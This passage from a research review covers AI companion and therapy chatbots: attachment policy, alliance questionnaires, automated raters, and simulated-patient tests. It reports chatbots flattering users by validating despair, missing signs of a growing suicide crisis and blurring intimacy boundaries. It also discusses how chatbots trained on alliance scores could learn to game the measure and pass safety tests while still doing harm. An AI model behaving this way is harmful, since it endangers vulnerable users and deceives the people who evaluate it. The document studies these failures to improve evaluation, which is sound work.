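The dates for Tennessee, Idaho and Nebraska come from a list by WashU Law, and other states may have passed laws since. Oregon's and Washington's laws go further than California's. Gluck notes that they extend to product design and optimising for engagement, and Orrick notes that they let individuals sue for damages.

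Laws already in force deal mainly with disclosure and suicide risk. An AI companion could probably display every reminder New York requires and still tell an adult that nobody else understands her. Limits on engagement tactics address exploitation more directly, but companies and courts have yet to work out what those limits mean in practice.

### Whether to discourage attachment, allow it or use it in treatment

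*Tool or Companion?* argues for discouraging attachment. It says that developers exploit a basic human bias when they give chatbots warmth and a personality, and that treating a chatbot as a companion is misleading and may harm vulnerable people in particular. Kirk's results on warmth support part of this argument.

If companies discouraged all attachment, many people would lose something they value to make a smaller number safer. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, three weeks with Replika did no measurable harm to people's social lives. Coldness can also hurt people, since some of those who said goodbye to Kirk's coldest model felt worse about it afterwards. People who are already attached would feel a sudden change most, as Replika's users did in 2023.

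OpenAI and Anthropic allow adults to become attached within limits. This approach fits the evidence better, because the average effects are small and most users don't seem to be harmed. Its weakness is that each company sets the limits, checks whether its own model keeps to them, and may earn more when the model exceeds them. The approach also relies on the model to notice dependence that may become apparent only over months. Outside researchers would need access to conversations over time, with users' consent, to find out whether the limits work.

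A clinic could go further and use the attachment in treatment. The clinic would provide much of what an ordinary chatbot lacks, including agreed goals, a clinician responsible for the patient, and a planned ending. Staff watched for emergencies in the trials of Therabot and Kai, but neither trial tested whether a patient's attachment to a chatbot can itself be useful. Researchers could test this by copying FEST and randomly assigning patients to a chatbot that discusses their feelings about it or to one that doesn't. They would have to follow patients for months after the chatbot was gone, because the treatment has failed if patients can't stop using it, even if their symptoms improve.

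For now, general-purpose assistants should allow adults to become attached, but should never claim to return the feeling, compete with other people for the user's time or make it hard to leave. Stricter rules for teenagers are reasonable, even without trials to support them, because teenagers are still learning how close relationships work. If a long randomised trial found that warm chatbots make adults lonelier, the case for discouraging attachment in adults would be much stronger.

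## Using alliance measures to evaluate chatbots

Developers mostly report on their models' outputs and seldom on how users fare. Alliance measures could provide some of this missing information, because they cover whether the user and the chatbot are working toward something the user wants. They are useful only as one part of an evaluation, since a chatbot can score high on alliance and still leave its users lonelier or more dependent on it.

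Researchers can ask users to rate the alliance, have people or language models rate it from transcripts, or have a language model play the user and then fill in the questionnaire. Each method measures something slightly different.

### Questionnaires for users

The quickest way to measure alliance with a chatbot is to take the WAI-SR and replace "therapist" with the chatbot's name. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) did this in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* with Clare, a mental health chatbot that people can text or call.

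Other researchers have written questionnaires for apps. Henson, Wisniewski and colleagues (2019), in *Digital mental health apps and the therapeutic alliance*, searched for studies of the alliance in smartphone treatments for serious mental illness. They found only five, none of which had tried to quantify patients' alliance with the app itself. They proposed the Digital Working Alliance Inventory (DWAI), which has six statements that users rate from 1 to 7. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance and Human-Computer Interaction* lists them:

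- Goals: "I trust this app to guide me toward my personal goals" and "I agree that the tasks within this app are important for my goals."
- Tasks: "I believe these app tasks will help me to address my problem" and "This app is easy to use and operate."
- Bond: "This app encourages me to accomplish tasks and make progress" and "This app supports me to overcome challenges."

Some of these statements fit Bordin's components poorly. An app can be easy to use even if the user thinks its exercises are pointless, and neither bond statement mentions trust, liking or respect. The poor fit shows in the results of *Engagement With Meditation Apps*, a survey of people who use such apps. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer statements that are meant to go together, was 0.85 for the whole questionnaire, 0.77 for goals and 0.68 for the bond, but only 0.40 for tasks. With two statements,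 an alpha of 0.40 implies that the answers correlate at only about 0.25. The total score may be usable, but the task score isn't, which is a problem because tasks predicted outcomes better than the bond did in internet therapy.

In *Assessing Therapeutic Alliance in the Context of mHealth Interventions*, Berry, Salter and colleagues (2018) checked more carefully which statements make sense for software. They took 28 statements from a questionnaire about therapists, replaced "therapist" with "app", and asked patients with early psychosis and mental health staff how relevant each one was. Seven of the 19 people who rated "The app finds it hard to understand me" called it irrelevant, while nobody said that of "I have confidence in the app and its techniques."

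Berry and her colleagues kept eight statements, reworded 16 and dropped four. They added one that compares the app to "having a member of my care team in my pocket", because patients had described it that way in interviews. The resulting 25-item mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM) covers bond, partnership, confidence, openness and the user's own initiative. Measuring openness is valuable because some people tell a chatbot things they hide from their therapist.

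However, the patients had used an app that couldn't hold a conversation. One complained that "you can't ask it questions". A language model can misunderstand its user or object to her plan, so some statements that seemed too human in 2018 may suit current chatbots.

Researchers keep adding questionnaires. *Exploring and validating themes of the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory* describes one that combines the usual components with three subscales specific to digital care. The trial in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* used another, with six statements rated from 1 to 6. This makes it hard to compare chatbots across studies, because a difference in scores may come from the questionnaire.

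Any of these questionnaires may also measure little more than satisfaction with a product. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* treats alliance and satisfaction as distinct, and cites critics who think the DWAI and mARM don't rethink the alliance enough for technology. Researchers could check by giving users both an alliance and a satisfaction questionnaire, then testing whether alliance scores still predict improvement among equally satisfied users.

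### Coding transcripts by hand

Trained observers can read a transcript and rate the alliance, or code the transcript for ruptures and repairs with the 3RS. This avoids relying on users who are too polite to complain on a form. But in human therapy, observers and clients often disagree, so observers' ratings should only supplement users' ratings.

The 3RS needs some changes before it suits chat. Coders normally divide a session into five-minute segments, but a user may leave a chatbot's question unanswered for three hours because she is at work. It would be better to divide the log by number of messages and give coders the time of each one. They would also need to look for signs of rupture that don't occur in a therapist's office:

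- The user rewords the same request several times.
- The user asks the chatbot to generate its answer again.
- The user abandons a conversation after a complaint and opens a new one.
- The chatbot withdraws, for example by replacing a warm conversation with a stock refusal.

Short answers are a weaker sign of withdrawal in text than in speech, since many people type briefly on a phone. Coders could compare the length of each message with that user's usual length. Two people should code the same logs independently, and researchers should report the coders' agreement on withdrawal and confrontation separately, because coders in human therapy agreed less about withdrawal.

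### Language models as raters

Hand coding millions of conversations takes too long, so several research groups have tried to automate it. In *CARE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict clients' answers to the WAI-SR after a session. They used 793 text-based counselling sessions from a Chinese platform, in which 82 clients wrote to human counsellors and then rated the alliance.

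GPT-4o drafted a reason for each of a client's 12 answers, using the transcript and the answer, and a counselling expert corrected the draft. One client gave a low rating for understanding what to change, and the expert explained that the counsellor had mostly encouraged the client to talk, without suggesting anything to do. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the ratings and these explanations, then tested it on clients who were not in the training data. The table shows how well different raters' scores correlated with the clients' own.

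| Rater | Goals | Tasks | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clients' counsellors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without special training | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| CARE | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

CARE's predictions were closer to the clients' ratings than the counsellors' ratings were, but the comparison is a little unfair because the counsellors filled in their own version of the questionnaire and weren't trying to guess their clients' answers. CARE also had almost no advantage over DeepSeek-R1 on tasks.

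The correlations make CARE look more accurate than it is. Clients' scores had standard deviations of 1.02 for goals, 1.06 for tasks and 0.93 for the bond, so guessing the average every time would give mean squared errors of about 1.04, 1.12 and 0.86. CARE's errors were 1.00, 1.05 and 0.70. It can rank sessions moderately well, but its estimate of a single session's score is typically off by about a point on a five-point scale. Because the sessions came from only 82 clients, CARE may also be better at telling satisfied clients from dissatisfied ones than at telling one client's good sessions from their bad ones.

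Two of CARE's mistakes involved clients who showed what looks like withdrawal. One arrived late and left early, but CARE predicted a high rating for respect because the client wrote politely. The other praised earlier sessions, then gave minimal replies and stopped taking part, and CARE gave too much weight to the praise.

An automated score is also a weak guide to whether people get better. Suppose CARE's scores relate to outcome only through clients' own ratings. With a correlation of 0.5 between CARE's scores and clients' ratings, and 0.278 between the alliance and outcome, the expected correlation between CARE's scores and outcome is 0.5 × 0.278, or about 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in outcomes.

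Li and colleagues tested CARE only on human counsellors. A chatbot may write more warmly and fluently than any of them, and CARE could overrate the chatbot if it gives too much weight to polite language. Researchers should test CARE on chatbot conversations that real users have rated before anyone uses it to compare chatbots.

### Simulated clients

Developers can also test a chatbot on simulated patients before any real person uses it. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to simulate 15 patients with alcohol use disorder who differed in age, severity and readiness to stop drinking. After each message from the chatbot, the simulated patient interpreted it, updated ten ratings such as hopelessness and craving, decided how to cope with the feeling, and then replied. After each session, the patient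 filled in the full Working Alliance Inventory. Gemini then wrote an account of the patient's week, including any relapse, dropout or suicide.

Steenstra and colleagues compared six conditions, each with 30 courses of treatment lasting up to four sessions:

- ChatGPT with almost no instructions.
- ChatGPT with instructions for motivational interviewing, in which the therapist helps people find their own reasons to change.
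- Gemini with the same instructions.
- Character.AI's popular "Psychologist" character.
- A deliberately harmful chatbot.
- A government booklet about drinking.

The Psychologist character received the highest alliance ratings after the first session, 56 points above the harmful chatbot, while the others scored 31 to 38 points above the harmful chatbot. The character also had the most psychological crises, in which a simulated patient lost touch with reality or dissociated severely. There were 13 with the character, 12 and 7 with the two versions of ChatGPT, 4 with the booklet and 2 with Gemini. The character did not differ significantly from either version of ChatGPT in the number of crises, and it ranked in the middle on all harmful events combined. Its high alliance ratings did not indicate the risk of these crises.

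The transcripts suggest how the results came about. One simulated patient compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine, and the character debated how to get through the tunnels instead of asking about the patient. In another exchange, it agreed that the patient's mind was a "torture machine". It kept the rapport by accepting each metaphor, and the patient became more hopeless. A clinician who reviewed the results recalled something similar from early in their own career, when clients liked them but outcomes "were really poor".

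These simulations are better for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen. Excluding the harmful chatbot, 13 of 150 simulated courses of treatment ended in suicide within four weeks, a far higher rate than in any ordinary alcohol service. The booklet had the most harmful events of the five remaining conditions, which is also implausible for a real booklet. The simulated patients may deteriorate too easily unless someone actively helps them.

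Nine clinicians and students rated the simulated patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5. Some found them convincing, but one said the dialogue was "like a dramatic Disney movie". Steenstra and colleagues also had the simulated patients complete standard questionnaires. Those assigned more hopelessness scored higher on a hopelessness scale (a correlation of 0.97). The correlation shows that the model followed its instructions, which it could do without resembling a real patient.

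*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) searched for failures more aggressively. It tested three small open mental health chatbots, which had given appropriate crisis resources in 85% to 92% of cases when a user directly mentioned suicide. A language model played users with different diagnoses and attachment styles. At each turn it chose among six moves, such as showing more distress, asking for validation or testing a boundary. The search returned more often to lines of conversation that had led to serious failures, while still trying new ones.

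It found 67 distinct ways for conversations to go wrong. In 19, the chatbot kept validating despair without offering another view or a way to cope. In 15, it missed signs of a growing crisis, and all three chatbots did this when users hinted at suicide over several messages. Nine involved blurred boundaries such as excessive intimacy, and six involved ruptures. In one conversation, a user began by feeling down and by the twelfth turn could see no point in continuing, and the chatbot replied that the exhaustion "is valid". Each reply was kind, so each would probably have passed a test on its own.

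The researchers were looking for failures, so the number 67 isn't a failure rate. Some of the 67 may also be false alarms. A second language model decided what counted as a failure. When Chandra and colleagues compared its labels with human ones, it scored 0.71 overall and 0.68 for ruptures on a measure where 1 is perfect. About three in ten of the ruptures it reported were wrong. A search that rewards whatever this model flags will tend to collect its mistakes, so people need to check the results. Three practitioners reviewed 12 of the transcripts and agreed in ten cases on whether there was a problem.

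### Two chatbots with the same score

Suppose researchers randomly assign 800 people with mild depression to one of two therapy chatbots, A and B, and measure the alliance after four weeks. Both chatbots average 3.97 on the WAI-SR, the same score that users gave Ash after six weeks. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Goals (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.4 |
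| Tasks (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Bond (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| WAI-SR average | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Emotional dependence after four weeks (0 to 100) | 15 | 41 |
| Separation distress after four weeks (0 to 100) | 20 | 58 |
| Weekly calls and meetings with friends, at the start | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Weekly calls and meetings with friends, after four weeks | 4.5 | 3.1 |

A clinic that saw only the average score would have no reason to prefer either chatbot, but their scores differ on the three components. People who use A know what they are working on and think the exercises make sense, while people who use B adore it but are less sure what it is for. That alone isn't a reason to reject B, because some people need to trust a helper before they can work on anything.

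The other figures favor A. B's users depend on it more and would be sadder to lose it, which might be acceptable if the rest of their lives were improving. But they also see less of their friends. The gap of 1.4 contacts a week between the groups is probably due to the chatbots, because the researchers assigned people at random and the groups started out equal. B seems to be a safe haven without being a secure base, so the clinic should choose A unless B treats depression much better.

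Different results could reverse this judgement. If B's users had begun to see more of their friends and could easily stop using B, their strong bond with it would be an advantage. A's high scores for goals and tasks would mean little if it agreed to whatever users proposed. Researchers could check this by having test users propose bad plans, such as Nadia's plan to stop going to meetings, and seeing whether A objects.

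Real profiles are likely to be flatter than these. Ash's highest and lowest components differed by only 0.28 points, so researchers need component scores reliable enough to detect small differences.

Real results can also be mixed. Among the 53 people who used Clare for four weeks and completed the questionnaires, alliance ratings rose slightly, from 3.20 to 3.40, a change that could be due to chance. Loneliness also rose, from 6.19 to 6.67 on a scale from 3 to 9, but distress fell and life satisfaction improved. Schäfer and colleagues had no control group, so they couldn't tell whether Clare caused any of these changes. People who sent more messages also tended to rate the alliance lower (correlations between −0.28 and −0.36), so heavy use shouldn't be taken as a sign of a strong alliance.

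### When the score becomes a training target

A measure often stops being informative once people are rewarded for raising it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose B's maker trains it to get higher alliance ratings. On the WAI-SR, clients rate a statement about having "a clearer understanding of what changes I can make". B could raise that rating by helping people understand their problems, or by ending every conversation with a confident list of changes. It could raise ratings of agreement on tasks by dropping any exercise that users dislike. Training would reinforce whichever method raised ratings most reliably, and dropping an exercise is easier than explaining why it might help.

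People in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues tended to prefer a sycophantic model, so training a chatbot on alliance ratings might well make it sycophantic. The company that trained it could then advertise its clinical-sounding score.

If CARE or a similar model supplied the reward in training, a chatbot could learn to produce conversations in which users sound polite, even though some of them would be withdrawing, because CARE tends to wrongly count politeness as respect. Training against simulated patients has the same weakness. Steenstra and colleagues warn that models could learn to pass particular safety tests while remaining able to do harm in new situations.

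Companies could reduce the problem by evaluating a chatbot with measures they did not use in training. Outside researchers could keep some simulated users secret and replace them regularly. Outcomes outside the conversation, such as returning to work, are harder for a chatbot to improve just by sounding helpful.

### A test battery

A better evaluation would combine four kinds of measure and report them separately, because a total would let a strong bond hide growing dependence.

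| Part | What researchers would do | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance profile | Give users the WAI-SR after two weeks and at the end, and report goals, tasks and bond | A high bond with low goals and tasks, or high scores from people who aren't improving |
| Rupture detection and repair | Run conversations with and without ruptures, continue them for several turns, and return to the subject the next day | The chatbot misses polite withdrawal, gives up a useful plan at the first complaint, or repeats the mistake |
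| Attachment and dependence | Measure separation distress and failed attempts to cut down, and offer users a different chatbot | Distress and dependence grow, or users feel unable to leave |
| Outcomes outside the chat | Track symptoms, sleep and contact with friends, and check again months later | Users do worse than a comparison group |

The conversations without ruptures matter because Lee and colleagues tested models only on conversations with ruptures. A chatbot that flags a rupture in every short answer from a user would do well on such a test but would be exhausting to talk to.

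Researchers should test chatbots with simulated users first, because this can expose dangerous failures without putting anyone at risk. Chatbots that pass could then be tested in a randomised trial with real people. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in contact with friends would take about 400 people per chatbot, and more if many drop out. Clare lost 94% of its active users within eight weeks, as Schäfer's study defined active use. Researchers should therefore also follow up with people who stop using a chatbot, because they may have left because it upset them or because they felt better.

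The battery would have to vary with the product. Someone who uses a companion chatbot for fun has no treatment goals to agree on, so dependence and life outside the chat matter more than the alliance profile. For a general-purpose assistant, researchers could select people who use it for emotional support, since ratings from people who use it for spreadsheets would be of little use.

### Comparison with existing benchmarks

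Existing tests of companionship and dependence mostly examine the chatbot's behaviour. INTIMA, which researchers at Hugging Face published in 2025, uses 368 messages like those people send to AI companions. The researchers classify each reply as encouraging companionship, maintaining a boundary or neither. Kirk's grading of commercial models, OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance and De Freitas's audit of goodbyes also examine the chatbot's behaviour.

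These tests are cheap and repeatable, so a developer can run them on every new version of a model. They would probably have caught an obvious problem with chatbot B, such as telling users that it needs them. But someone must first decide which replies are harmful. The same warm reply might help one user call a friend and keep another at home, and the tests would give it the same grade in both cases.

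A few tests estimate the effect on the user. Chandra and colleagues cite EmoAgent, in which simulated vulnerable users completed a depression questionnaire. Symptoms worsened in 34% of the simulations. This comes closer to measuring harm, but the simulated users are language models. Sharma's study of Claude used real conversations but couldn't follow individual users.

The battery's advantage is that it measures both the chatbot's behaviour and what happens to the people who use it. But it would take months and cost far more than quick tests, so it can't replace them for routine updates. A sensible compromise is to run the full battery occasionally and use the results to find out which quick tests predict harm to users. If models that do badly on INTIMA don't make people more dependent, developers should stop using it to predict dependence.

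### What still needs validation

Researchers don't know whether people mean the same thing when they rate a chatbot as when they rate a therapist. If the measure has what statisticians call measurement invariance, two people with equally good working relationships should give the same answers, whether their helper is human or not. Schäfer and colleagues doubt that this holds, because ratings of a chatbot may reflect satisfaction, expectations or a tendency to see the chatbot as human.

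To test this, researchers could ask people to explain their answers aloud. They could also give everyone the same written counselling, tell half that it comes from a person and half that it comes from an AI, and compare the answers to each question. If the label changes answers about respect much more than answers about exercises, an average bond score of 4 doesn't mean the same thing for a chatbot as it does for a therapist.

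Reliability is a more basic problem. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial*, the plan for a study of an app for adolescents, notes that the DWAI has not been rigorously evaluated. Berry and colleagues said the same of the mARM when they published it. Researchers should check that scores stay reasonably stable when neither the user's experience nor the chatbot has changed. Companies often update their models, so studies also need to record which version people used.

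Evidence that the scores predict improvement is mixed. *Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Fully Automated Mental Health Smartphone Apps* found only two studies that tested this. In the meditation-app study by Simon Goldberg's group, DWAI scores were only weakly associated with falls in distress (β = −0.17 and −0.13). The other study adapted a questionnaire about therapists for use with an app and found no significant association. Neither app was a chatbot. The newer systems Ash and Kai have produced more encouraging results, but researchers still have to rule out early improvement as the explanation.

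Finally, researchers need to compare simulated users with real ones. They could test the same chatbots with both and see whether the rankings and failures match. This would take more chatbots than most studies include, because with only six, even a rank correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant. It would also help to have different language models play the users, because a model may respond unusually well to a chatbot built on similar technology.
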